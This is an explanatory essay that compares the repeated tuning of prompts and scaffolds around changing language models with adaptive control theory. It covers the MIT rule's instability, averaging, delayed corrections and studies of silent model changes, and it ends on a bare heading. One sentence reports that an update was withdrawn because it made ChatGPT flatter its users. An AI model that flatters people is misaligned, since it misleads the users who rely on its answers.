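# Adaptive Control Instability and the Tuning of Scaffolds Around Changing Language Models

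## What is adaptive control, and how is tuning a scaffold like it?

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that deals with controllers that revise their own settings while they run. It developed in the 1950s through work on autopilots. As Annaswamy and Fradkov recount in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), constant settings would have confined high-performance aircraft to a small part of the speeds and altitudes they could reach. The field has since produced a large body of theory and many industrial successes, but some controllers worked well for a long time and then went unstable. Engineers who build software agents on language models (AI systems that generate text and can call other programs) now follow a similar loop. They change the instructions and tools around the model, measure what happens, and change them again.

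### The feedback loop

A car's cruise control is an example of feedback control. The *plant*, the thing being controlled, is the car on its road. The driver sets a *reference*, say 100 km/h. A sensor measures the actual speed, and the difference between the two is the *error*. The *controller*, a small program, turns the error into a throttle command. Hills and wind, which also affect the speed, are *disturbances*. The loop is closed because the throttle changes the speed, which the controller then uses to adjust the throttle. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to a textbook on feedback, says that feedback can keep a system on target even when the plant's own properties change, but warns that it can also cause instability.

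A little arithmetic shows both. Polderman (1989), in *Adaptive control & identification*, works with a plant that has one equation:

y(k+1) = a·y(k) + b·u(k)

Here y(k) is the error at step k and u(k) is the controller's correction. a sets how much of the error persists without correction, and b sets how strongly the correction acts. If the controller applies u(k) = f·y(k), each step multiplies the error by a + bf, so the error shrinks toward zero whenever a + bf lies between −1 and 1. With a = 1, b = 1 and f = −0.5, the multiplier is 0.5, and an error of 8 goes to 4, 2, 1. If the plant then changes so that b = 5 while f stays the same, the multiplier becomes −1.5, and an error of 8 goes to −12, 18, −27.

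### What makes a loop adaptive

An adaptive controller has a second loop that surrounds the first and changes f. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the definition to a 1957 paper by Drenick and Shahbender, which describes an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. James Watt's governor reacts to conditions, closing a steam valve when the engine runs too fast and opening it when the engine runs too slow, but Polderman declines to call it adaptive because it may suit only the one engine. Polderman also describes an ore crusher that ran at 77% of capacity under a fixed controller, which had to be set cautiously enough for the worst ore, and at 91% under an adaptive one.

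There are two ways to build the second loop. An *indirect* scheme contains an identifier, a routine that estimates a and b from the plant's measured behaviour and then computes f from the estimates. Those estimates and the equation they belong to make up the *identified model*. A *direct* scheme adjusts f from the error alone, without estimating a and b. One of Polderman's direct examples applies a correction of −k times the error and increases k at a rate equal to the error squared. In continuous time the error then obeys dy/dt = (a − bk)·y. The gain k grows as long as there is an error. Once k passes a/b, the error starts to shrink and k levels off. The rule works for every a and every positive b, but it needs b to be positive because with a negative b each increase in k would raise the error's growth rate.

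Indirect schemes usually rely on *certainty equivalence*, meaning the controller acts on the current estimate as if it were true. This can work even when the estimate is wrong. Suppose a plant has a = 1 and b = 1, but the identifier settles on a = 2 and b = 2. To cancel an error of y under the wrong values, the controller applies a correction of −2y/2 = −y. On the true plant, that correction also brings the error to exactly zero, where it stays, so no later measurement will show that the identified model is wrong.

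Certainty equivalence can also fail. In the Stanford lecture *System identification and adaptive control*, Richards (2023) points out that even an estimate that is converging to the true value may be bad enough in the meantime to destabilise the plant. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) repeats a well-known warning that indirect schemes for linear plants with quadratic costs can be unstable unless the estimates converge to the true values. Designers therefore add exploratory inputs, which somewhat reduce performance.

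The reference in cruise control is a single number. An aircraft needs a more detailed one because a pilot can move the stick faster than any airframe can respond. The designer supplies a *reference model*, a simulated aircraft that responds in the desired way, and feeds it the same stick movements. The adaptive rule then adjusts the controller using the difference between the real and simulated responses. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the purpose of the reference model is to restrict the target to behaviour that the plant can follow.

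*Persistent excitation* means that the inputs vary enough, over every stretch of time, to determine every adjustable value. Polderman uses a gambler and two slot machines to show what can go wrong without it. The gambler plays each machine ten times, then always plays whichever has paid better so far. Suppose the better machine pays 30% of the time and the worse one 20%. There is about a 2.5% chance that the better machine pays nothing in its ten games while the worse one pays at least once. The gambler then stays with the worse machine forever, and the better machine's record stays at zero because nobody plays it. A feedback loop has the same problem because its past results determine its next inputs.

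*Unmodeled dynamics* are behaviours of the plant that the identified model has no parameters to represent. For example, a model of an aircraft might treat the wings as rigid. Real wings bend, and no choice of parameter values in the rigid model will reproduce the bending. Engineers often leave such behaviours out on purpose to keep the computation simple.

### Three time scales

*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) reviews adaptive schemes that proved deficient for reasons that were not obvious at first. It distinguishes three time scales in an adaptive system: those of the closed loop, the identification, and the plant's own variation.

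A ship's autopilot involves three time scales. The ship responds to its rudder within a minute or so, estimating that response takes many manoeuvres, and the ship's loading and the depth of water under it vary over hours or days. Each process should be clearly slower than the one before it. If the identifier changes the steering law before the ship has settled, its measurements mix the effects of the old and new settings. If the ship changes faster than the identifier can estimate, the estimate is always out of date. Polderman acknowledges that most of the theory assumes a plant with constant laws, and that engineers commonly believe the same controllers will still work if the laws change slowly.

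### A coding agent revised every week

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, a language model that reads a code repository, edits files and runs programs until it has finished a task. An outside provider supplies the model, and the company supplies the *scaffold*, which is everything around the model that the company's engineers can edit: the system prompt (instructions included with every task), the choice of tools, the memory files and the control code. Many authors call this the harness, and *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which automates revisions to the harness, counts execution limits and feedback loops as part of it.

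The company's *evaluation suite* is a set of 200 tasks from its own past work, each with automatic checks. Every Monday an engineer, the *editor*, runs the agent on all of them. This week 140 pass. The editor reads the 60 failures, finds a group in which the agent stopped without running the project's tests, adds an instruction about this to the system prompt, and runs the suite again. Now 149 pass, so the editor keeps the change and repeats the process the following Monday.

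The numbers are invented, but the practice is ordinary. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci* recommends starting with 20 to 50 real tasks, running them on a schedule and after every change to the agent's configuration, and reviewing any change that lowers the pass rate. In its worked example about an insurer, someone shortens the agent's instruction file and drops a line against logging full responses, assuming other safeguards cover it. On the next run the agent logs a customer's name and phone number, a check fails, and the line goes back in. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes a version from Google in which a language model rewrites its own system prompt until a failing test passes, with no human in the inner loop. The remaining tests check for damage elsewhere.

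The measurement is noisy. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a task which passes on one run may fail on the next. With 200 independent tasks and a pass rate of 70%, the number of passes can have a standard deviation of up to about 6.5 between runs, and the difference between two runs can have a standard deviation of up to about 9. So the rise from 140 to 149 might be due to the new instruction, or to luck, which could produce a rise that large about one time in six.

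| Control diagram | Ship's autopilot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Ship, load and water | Language model with the tools and repository it acts on |
| Controller | Steering law | Scaffold |
| Adjustable values | Numbers in the steering law | Wording of the system prompt |
| Reference | Course to hold | Checks that define an acceptable result |
| Disturbance | Waves and gusts | Random variation between runs |
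| Error | Course minus heading | Failed tasks out of 200 |
| Identifier or direct rule | Estimation or update routine | Editor |
| Identified model | Estimated response to the rudder | Editor's diagnosis of the failures |

An editor who diagnoses failures before rewriting the prompt is using an indirect scheme. The editor then writes the fix as if the diagnosis were correct, an assumption called certainty equivalence. A program that tries several prompts and keeps the one that scores best is closer to a direct scheme.

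### Where the match is close

The coding agent has the same nested loops as the autopilot. In the inner loop, which the scaffold governs, the agent works through a task by calling a tool, getting a result and acting on it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the scaffold as a controller and the language model as the random policy it governs. The paper also shows that the scaffold can affect performance substantially. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one scaffold and 55.4% in another. The weekly revision of the scaffold is the outer loop. Like the autopilot's outer loop, it runs on measured error and has to work with partial knowledge of a plant that somebody else may alter.

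The time scales also match, at least in principle. One task takes minutes or hours, one revision takes a week, and major new versions of a language model tend to come more than a week apart. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week across five open-source coding scaffolds, and observed that scaffolds evolve much faster than providers retrain language models. But a provider can replace or adjust a language model overnight, between the two runs that an editor means to compare, whereas a ship's load does not usually change in the middle of a turn.

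### Where it is loose

A ship with a steering gain of 0.50 behaves more like one with a gain of 0.51 than one with a gain of 0.90. Text has no natural distance of this kind. Deleting "not" from an instruction has a large effect, while rewriting a whole page may change nothing. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes how small differences in phrasing, formatting or word order can significantly change behaviour. *Adaptation gain*, which is how far the adjustable values move for a given measured error, therefore has no obvious meaning for a prompt. Edits are also discrete, and a language model asked twice to improve the same prompt will often write two different ones.

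The error signal in scaffold tuning resembles the one in adaptive control less than it seems to. Some automatic tuners ask a language model to criticise an answer and treat the criticism as a "textual gradient", a direction in which to move the prompt. A real gradient computed from false targets should push the prompt the wrong way. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this on three sets of questions by giving the tuner wrong answers as if they were right, and found no significant loss of accuracy. They explain that tuned prompts mostly pick up general advice about format and method, and seldom a lesson from any particular question. The tests could detect only large effects, and withholding the answers altogether did lower accuracy on one set of logic puzzles. Still, the wrong answers did little visible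 harm, whereas a wrong sign would wreck Polderman's direct rule.

The deepest difference is that nobody has equations for a language model working in a repository. Adaptive control, according to Annaswamy and Fradkov, takes the form of the plant's equations as known and only their parameters as unknown. The editor's diagnosis is an identified model only in a loose sense, and it leaves out nearly everything about the plant.

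Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study physical plants steered by AI agents that may adjust parameters, switch tools, rearrange the workflow or rewrite the goal. Standard proofs establish stability for slow parameter adjustment alone and for sufficiently infrequent switching alone. But the two interact, and combining them can make the system unstable, even when equations describe it. A single scaffold edit may well combine several changes too, by rewording the prompt, adding a tool and reordering the steps.

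### Model change and parameter drift

The word "drift" has several unrelated meanings. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, uses "model drift" for quiet changes in a hosted language model when the customer has changed nothing. Its example is a travel assistant that sometimes stops listing non-stop flights first after an unannounced update. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses "version drift" for changes in how a provider delivers the same language model, and "product drift" for cases where the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind a name. Zhang and colleagues use "context drift" for the loss of relevant information from a language model's working text during one long task. In control engineering, "parameter drift" is drift in an adaptive controller's own settings, which *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive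 Vibration Suppression* (2026) treats as a well-known practical limitation of such controllers.

A *model change* is a change in the language model's behaviour under an unchanged scaffold, whether or not the provider announces it. For example, the provider updates the model on a Wednesday, and the same prompt then passes 120 of the 200 tasks instead of 149. *Parameter drift* is slow movement of the controller's adjustable values in directions that the data do not constrain. Suppose that none of the 200 tasks involves a database. Over thirty Mondays, edits made for other reasons gradually reword the prompt's paragraph on database changes, and this rewording does not affect the score. In physical loops, parameter drift can end in a *burst*, a sudden, temporary loss of stability after a long period of good performance.

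Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that users regularly blame the language model when an agent gets worse after a scaffold update. To isolate the scaffold's effect, they held the language model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of one scaffold, Qwen Code, on 50 tasks. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, though a test of 50 tasks could miss a gain of a few points. Later releases used nearly twice as many tool calls and tokens (the units of text that providers bill for).

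The editor of the coding agent can run a check that takes less work by keeping the first week's prompt unchanged and scoring it alongside the current one. If the old prompt's score clearly falls, that suggests the cause is the language model or its surroundings. If only the current prompt's score falls, the edits are the more likely cause. Neither score will show parameter drift, because the suite has no task whose result would be affected by it.

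## How do language models change beneath the scaffolds built on them?

The score of the first week's prompt may drop because the provider announced a model upgrade, retired an old version, changed the version it serves without telling anyone, or introduced a fault into the systems that run it. All four happened in 2025 and 2026.

### Upgrades and retirements

An upgrade can change how much a scaffold setting matters, as well as how high the agent scores. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes a scaffold tested on BrowseComp, a test of web search. The scaffold used compaction, in which the language model summarises its earlier work to save space. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% whatever the compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 84%. An editor who had tested the budget only on Sonnet 4.5 would have concluded that it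 made no difference. In the equation y(k+1) = a·y(k) + b·u(k), the change in the budget's effect is a change in b, the strength of the correction. Opus is also a more expensive class of language model than Sonnet, so only the step from 68% to 84% is an upgrade within the same class.

A newer version of a language model can be better on average and still fail at some tasks the older version got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) kept the prompts fixed, swapped in a newer version of the model, and counted the relevance judgements that went from right to wrong. Under one prompt, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right. Llama 3 got wrong 21.8% of those that Llama 3.1 got right, so the upgrade was worthwhile on balance. A second prompt produced much higher losses in nearly every model family, so the losses depend partly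 on the scaffold. Providers occasionally withdraw an upgrade, as OpenAI did in 2025 with one that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

When a provider retires a model, applications have to move off it, because requests to the old version fail after the shutdown date. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired language model, and compared their dates with the providers' announcements. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of the moves came after the shutdown. In the uncorrected sample, the median move came 39 days after it. Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku on 19 February 2026 with 62 days' notice, and 97% of the recorded moves were late. For OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, about 13% of the moves were late. Two coders read a sample of the changes and classed 40% of the genuine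 late moves as repairs to a running product and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure, so a late move does not always mean that the application broke.

Some applications failed without anyone noticing. In 8% of the genuine moves, the code had caught the error and returned something else instead. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In another, an analysis feature failed silently for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026. Only 4.5% of the developers' descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, which suggests that few developers measured whether the replacement worked as well.

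### Unannounced changes

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over several months and, according to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), found substantial shifts in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the study compared versions that were openly different.

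To find out whether a language model changes while its name stays the same, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the next token. These probabilities vary from one request to the next, so the researchers compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged only large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. All but three affected models with public weights, whose users might have expected more stability. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, the providers Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

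Most endpoints do not return probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore looked for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. A language model gives each token i a score z_i and picks it with probability

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose two tokens are tied, and a small update raises one of the scores by 0.01. At T = 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and it would take over a hundred thousand samples to detect this reliably. At T = 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few samples are enough.

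Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study, though eight changes are a small basis for a yearly rate. One has a known cause. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. The company listed this in its changelog, but an application that kept using the old name could have run on the replacement indefinitely without its developers knowing. Neither detection method measures whether the answers get better or worse, so the effect on a scaffold's score could range from none to severe.

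### Faults that look like a worse language model

Serving faults can change a model's outputs even when its weights stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) note that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, even though the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar episode in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

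| Change | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten long waits | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| Prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 | 16 April | 20 April |

All three changes were to Anthropic's own scaffold. They did not affect the API that outside programs use to call Claude directly, but they did affect Claude Code and Anthropic's agent toolkit. For an engineer who builds on either, Anthropic's scaffold is part of the plant.

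Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The word limits had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. They used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. On the coding agent's suite of 200 tasks, a drop of three percentage points would be six tasks, well within the normal variation between two runs. The three changes also began at different times and affected different users, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

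### Does a tuned scaffold suit the next language model?

Anthropic added the word limits to try to fit the scaffold to Opus 4.7, a new language model that tended to write more than its predecessor. It makes similar adjustments to Claude Code before each release.

Sometimes adjusting a scaffold means removing parts of it. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window, the text it can work from at one time, filled up. Anthropic's engineers responded by clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with notes from the old one. Opus 4.5 did not finish early when they ran it in the same scaffold, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" for that model.

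It can be hard to tell which parts of a scaffold a newer language model no longer needs. In a post about a scaffold for building whole applications, an engineer at Anthropic describes cutting it back drastically, then failing to match the earlier results or tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped a structure that divided the work into short sprints, but kept a planning agent because the applications had fewer features without it. A separate agent that checked the work still helped on the hardest builds but was a waste on easier ones. These are one engineer's judgements of a few builds, but unneeded parts can be expensive. In one comparison on Opus 4.5, the full scaffold cost over 20 times as much to run as a single agent.

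Several research groups have tuned a scaffold on one language model and run it unchanged on another, where it often still beats the default. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold tuned with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other language models tested, by 3.8 to 23.3 percentage points. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold tuned with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0% to 73.8%.

Other results are weaker. The ten scaffolds in *VERSE* (2026) gave an average gain close to zero on a new language model. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B on security tasks by 12.2 points. The tuning method seems to matter too. *AutoSaddler* (2026) compares three automatic methods by tuning scaffolds on Opus 4.6 and then running them on the weaker Haiku 4.5. The default scaffold scored 30.0%, and the tuned ones scored 30.2%, 31.4%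 and 35.6%.

Reusing only a prompt with a different model also has mixed results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 49 pairings in which one language model used a prompt tuned for another. Accuracy rose in 31 and fell in 16. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), borrowed system prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a test of logical inference.

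Beating the default is a low bar for a company that has spent months on tuning, and a borrowed scaffold usually does worse than one tuned for the new language model itself. In *Reinforcement Building*, the scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's score by 24.5 points, while the one built for Gemma raised it by 32.2. The prompts in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) gave an average gain of 3.5 points on the language model they came from and 1.3 on others. In the chess experiments, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro did better with one borrowed prompt than with any tuned for it.

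*VERSE* offers a plausible explanation for the mixture. Fixes carry over to a new language model when they address mistakes that many models make, such as misplaced quotation marks in shell commands, but not when they address one model's quirks.

Most of these experiments swap between language models from different companies or of different sizes, whereas an upgrade usually replaces a model with a closely related one. *Harness^2* (2026) includes one such upgrade. A scaffold tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash and moved unchanged to Gemini 3.7 Flash beat the default scaffold by 0.3 points on coding and 6.4 on office work. On GLM-5, from a different company, the same scaffold gained 17.3 points on coding. The coding gain may have been smaller on the newer Gemini because it was already better at coding without a tuned scaffold.

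### Refitting the scaffold

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance refitting the scaffold can recover after a move to a cheaper language model. In one task, an agent processes a company's equipment requests. It has to keep every department within its budget plus an emergency reserve, tell each manager what the request costs, and apply a reduction policy to departments that are still over. In the same general-purpose scaffold, the large Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.3% at about 22 cents a task, and the small Gemma 4 26B scored 75.0%.

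An automatic editor then rewrote the scaffold for Gemma. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro to read the records of Gemma's attempts, diagnose the failures and propose edits, with a budget of $20 per search. The researchers used 20 of the 100 versions of the task to develop edits and 20 to choose between the resulting scaffolds, and held back the other 60 for the final test. They ran three searches and kept the scaffold that did best on the 20 selection tasks. This scaffold gave Gemma a step-by-step procedure and fewer tools, and blocked it from sending the same message to the same person twice. With it, Gemma scored 98.3% at 1.7 cents a task, or 8% of Gemini's cost. The two models were practically level, since the one-point gap between their scores is less than one task in 60.

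Refitting did not always work this well. It brought significant improvements in 16 of the 21 combinations of seven business tasks and three small language models, but closed the gap with Gemini in only seven of them. Ministral 3 8B scored zero on two of the tasks before and after refitting. On managing a shopping website, Gemma rose from 1.1% to 45.6%, still far below Gemini's 76.7%. The gains were largest where every version of a task followed the same routine. Gemini kept the general-purpose scaffold, so it might have improved with refitting as well.

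The three small language models also failed in different ways. Ministral had trouble with the file-editing tools, for example, while Qwen3-Coder sometimes wrote its tool calls in the wrong format. Yang and colleagues conclude that engineers need to repeat the tuning each time they switch small language models.

### Still periods and jumps

The language model stays the same most of the time. At 0.86 unannounced changes a year, an editor who revises the scaffold weekly would make about 60 revisions between changes. Kim cites trackers that put the life of a version at 6 to 12 months, which allows 26 to 52 weekly revisions before the editor has to switch versions. On average, the model changes slowly enough for adaptive control, but each change is abrupt.

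The monitoring studies cannot rule out gradual change. Day-to-day comparisons would miss it, and prompts with tied tokens make even a tiny change look like a jump. A provider can also move users to a new version in stages, and several small jumps can be hard to tell apart, as they were in Claude Code.

A jump is harder for a controller to handle than a gradual change of the same size. In the cruise control example with a = 1, suppose the controller makes an estimate b̂ of b once a week and chooses the correction that would cancel the error exactly if b̂ were right. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − b/b̂. If b rises from 1 to 5 over 100 weeks, by 0.04 a week, the estimate is never more than a week out of date and the multiplier stays between −0.04 and 0, so one step shrinks an error of 8 to −0.32 at worst. If b instead stays at 1 for 99 weeks and then jumps to 5, the multiplier is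 −4 until the next estimate, and an error of 8 becomes −32, then 128, then −512.

The number of failed tasks cannot grow without limit like this, but an editor who relies on old measurements can still have a badly outdated estimate of performance. Suppose the coding agent passed 149 tasks every week until the Wednesday update cut the number to 120. An editor who averages the last ten scores to smooth out the noise will get 146 the following Monday, and the average will not reach 120 for ten weeks.

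## Why can adapting too fast make a loop unstable?

An editor could respond to a sudden change by making a large correction after every new score instead of averaging, but a large correction based on old information can make the error grow. This problem arose with one of the earliest adaptive control rules, the MIT rule, which Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1958.

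### The MIT rule

In *Dynamics of Adaptive Control*, Mareels (1986) traces the rule to a problem with aircraft, whose response to the controls varies with the pressure of the oncoming air. In the simplest version, an unknown positive gain k_p multiplies the plant's input. The controller multiplies the pilot's command r by an adjustable gain k_c and passes the result to the plant. A reference model receives the same command and has the same dynamics as the plant, but its gain k_m is known. The plant's output y_p therefore matches the reference output y_m when k_c = k_m/k_p.

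The MIT rule is gradient descent on the squared error. With e = y_p − y_m, it moves k_c in the direction that reduces e²:

dk_c/dt = −(constant)·e·∂e/∂k_c

Only y_p depends on k_c, so the derivative ∂e/∂k_c is the output that the plant would produce with k_c = 1. Nobody can measure that output while k_c has some other value, but it is proportional to y_m if the plant and the reference model have the same dynamics. Substituting y_m and combining the positive constants into an adaptation gain g gives the rule:

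dk_c/dt = −g·e·y_m

The derivation treats k_c as constant, but the rule keeps changing it. The plant's output depends on recent values of k_c, so a fast rule keeps correcting an error that its earlier corrections have already dealt with. Annaswamy and Fradkov link the rule's instability to this kind of lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters.

An MIT adaptive system made its first test flights on an F-101A fighter in the summer of 1961, according to lecture slides from LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty. Mareels reports that trials with aircraft dynamics produced unpredicted instability, and that engineers lost confidence in adaptive rules built on intuition. Anderson still calls the rule's failure "unpredictable".

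### Instability from a larger command

A constant command is enough to show the problem. Suppose the plant has the transfer function 1/(s² + as + b), which means that its output obeys

y″ + a·y′ + b·y = k_p·k_c·R

where R is the size of the command and each prime is a rate of change. Take b = 1, so that the reference output settles at k_m·R. Differentiating the equation for the error once and substituting the MIT rule for the rate of change of k_c gives

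e‴ + a·e″ + b·e′ + g·k_m·k_p·R²·e = 0

The Routh test, a standard stability check for equations of this form, shows that the error decays to zero only if the product of the two middle coefficients is larger than the last coefficient. The loop is therefore unstable when g·k_m·k_p·R² exceeds ab.

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = k_m = k_p = 1, the limit is 2. A command of R = 1 gives a value of 1, which is below the limit, so the loop is stable and each oscillation of the error is about 36% as large as the one before. With the same plant, controller and g, a command of R = 2 gives 4, and each oscillation is about 2.1 times as large as the one before. The command has such a large effect because it enters twice. A larger R makes the plant respond more strongly to a given change in k_c, and it makes the rule change k_c more for a given error. An engineer who tested only small commands would therefore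 miss the instability.

Stability depends on how the command varies as well as on its size. Mareels shows that a plant with a single stage of lag is stable under any constant command, whatever the value of g, but can become unstable when the command oscillates, even if the reference model matches the plant exactly. The boundary between stable and unstable combinations of gain and frequency is so intricate that Mareels had to compute it numerically. It resembles the boundary for the Mathieu equation, which describes a pendulum whose pivot moves up and down. Engineers in 1961 had no simple formula for predicting which manoeuvres were safe.

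### Averaging

The missing theory is much simpler when adaptation is slow. If g is small, k_c hardly moves while the plant responds or the command goes through a cycle. *Averaging* uses this separation of time scales. It holds k_c fixed, works out the average push that the rule gives it over many cycles, and then lets k_c follow that average:

dk_c/dt ≈ −g·(α·k_c − β)

Here β is the average of y_m², and α is the average of y_m times the output the plant would have with k_c = 1. If α is positive, k_c settles near β/α. If α is negative, k_c moves away from that value, and a smaller g only slows it.

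For a command with one frequency, α is positive when the plant's output and the reference output are less than 90° out of phase. For a command with several frequencies, the sum of their contributions has to be positive, where each contribution depends on the frequency's energy, the strength of both responses at that frequency and the cosine of the phase difference between them.

In one of Mareels's examples, the reference model has a one-second delay that the plant, 1/(s + 1), lacks. At a frequency of 2 radians per second, the outputs of the model and the plant are 2 radians (115°) out of phase. With k_p = 1 and a command of amplitude 1, α is about −0.042. If g = 0.1, the distance of k_c from β/α doubles about every 167 seconds. Cutting g to 0.01 lengthens the doubling time to 28 minutes, but the distance still grows. Adding an equally large component to the command at 1 radian per second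 adds 0.135 to α, which makes α positive and the loop stable for small g.

Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, proved a general version for several parameters. They assume a stable plant and periodic, persistently exciting signals. A function H(jω) describes how the loop turns parameter errors at each frequency ω into measured error. Averaging the product of the signals and their versions filtered through H gives a matrix. For small enough gains, the loop is stable if all the eigenvalues of this matrix have positive real parts, and unstable if any has a negative real part. This means slow adaptation is stable if the signals' energy, weighted by H, is mostly at frequencies where the real part of H is positive.

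If too much of the signal energy lies at frequencies where the real part of H is negative, the parameters drift until the loop is unstable, however small the gain is. This slow drift instability has a different cause from the parameter drift of a prompt that no task tests. Here the signals do determine the parameters, but on average the rule moves the parameters in the wrong direction. The theorem applies only near the intended operating point, because it assumes that the signals do not depend on the parameters.

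Averaging also changed how engineers compared adaptive rules. A later rule, derived from a Lyapunov function (an energy-like quantity that cannot increase), replaces y_m in the MIT rule with the command r, giving dk_c/dt = −g·e·r. With a perfect reference model, it can be stable at any adaptation gain g, though simulations by Rohrs and colleagues in the 1980s cast doubt on such rules when the plant has unmodeled dynamics. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1989) compares the two rules on a plant with a small extra lag omitted from the reference model. The correct value of k_c is 1.0. At a command frequency of 3.9 radians per second, k_c settles at 1.059 under the MIT rule and 21.5 under the Lyapunov rule. At 4.1 radians per second, it settles at 1.066 under the MIT rule, while the Lyapunov rule is unstable.

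The averaging theorems require a small gain, but Åström reports that the averaging approximation is often good at large gains too. Mareels finds that the largest gain the proofs allow is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the command, as in the example with R = 1 and R = 2. Faster adaptation can be safe if the command changes slowly compared with both the plant and the adaptation, but the Routh limit still applies.

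### Corrections that answer old scores

A team editing prompts can face a similar lag. Suppose it wants the coding agent's final reports to average 200 words, and adjusts a target length in the system prompt. Let x(t) be the number of words by which the reports exceed 200 under version t. Each revision tries to remove a fraction γ of the excess, but the latest measurement comes from a version d revisions old:

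x(t+1) = x(t) − γ·x(t−d)

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, gives the exact condition for x to shrink to zero from any starting point, crediting earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis:

0 < γ < 2·cos(dπ/(2d+1))

The table shows what happens if the reports have been 80 words too long for some time and the team then starts making full corrections (γ = 1).

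| Delay d | Limit on γ | Excess words after each of eight revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, −80, −80, 0, 80, 80, 0, −80 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0, −80, −160, −160, −80, 80, 240, 320 |

With d = 2, the first revision fixes the problem, but the team bases the next two on measurements taken before the fix. By the time the team sees that the reports are too short, it has cut them by another 160 words.

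The delay d is measured in revisions, so the team can shorten it by revising less often. If users' reports take three weeks to arrive and the team revises weekly, d is 2. If the team instead revises every three weeks, d is 0 and the limit on γ rises from 0.618 to 2. Revising less often need not slow the correction of errors. With d = 2, the best constant γ is about 0.15, which in the long run removes about 70% of the error every three weeks. Revising once every three weeks removes at least as much with any γ between about 0.7 and 1.3.

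The same equation applies to training neural networks. When many machines train one network without waiting for each other, some updates use gradients computed from old weights. In *At Stability's Edge*, Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019) show that near a solution, the learning rate times the steepness of the error surface takes the place of γ. For long delays, the largest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the delay. To test this, they took a trained image classifier and continued training it with a delay at various learning rates. As the delay increased, the highest rate at which the network stayed at its solution fell as predicted.

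### Where the equation stops applying to prompts

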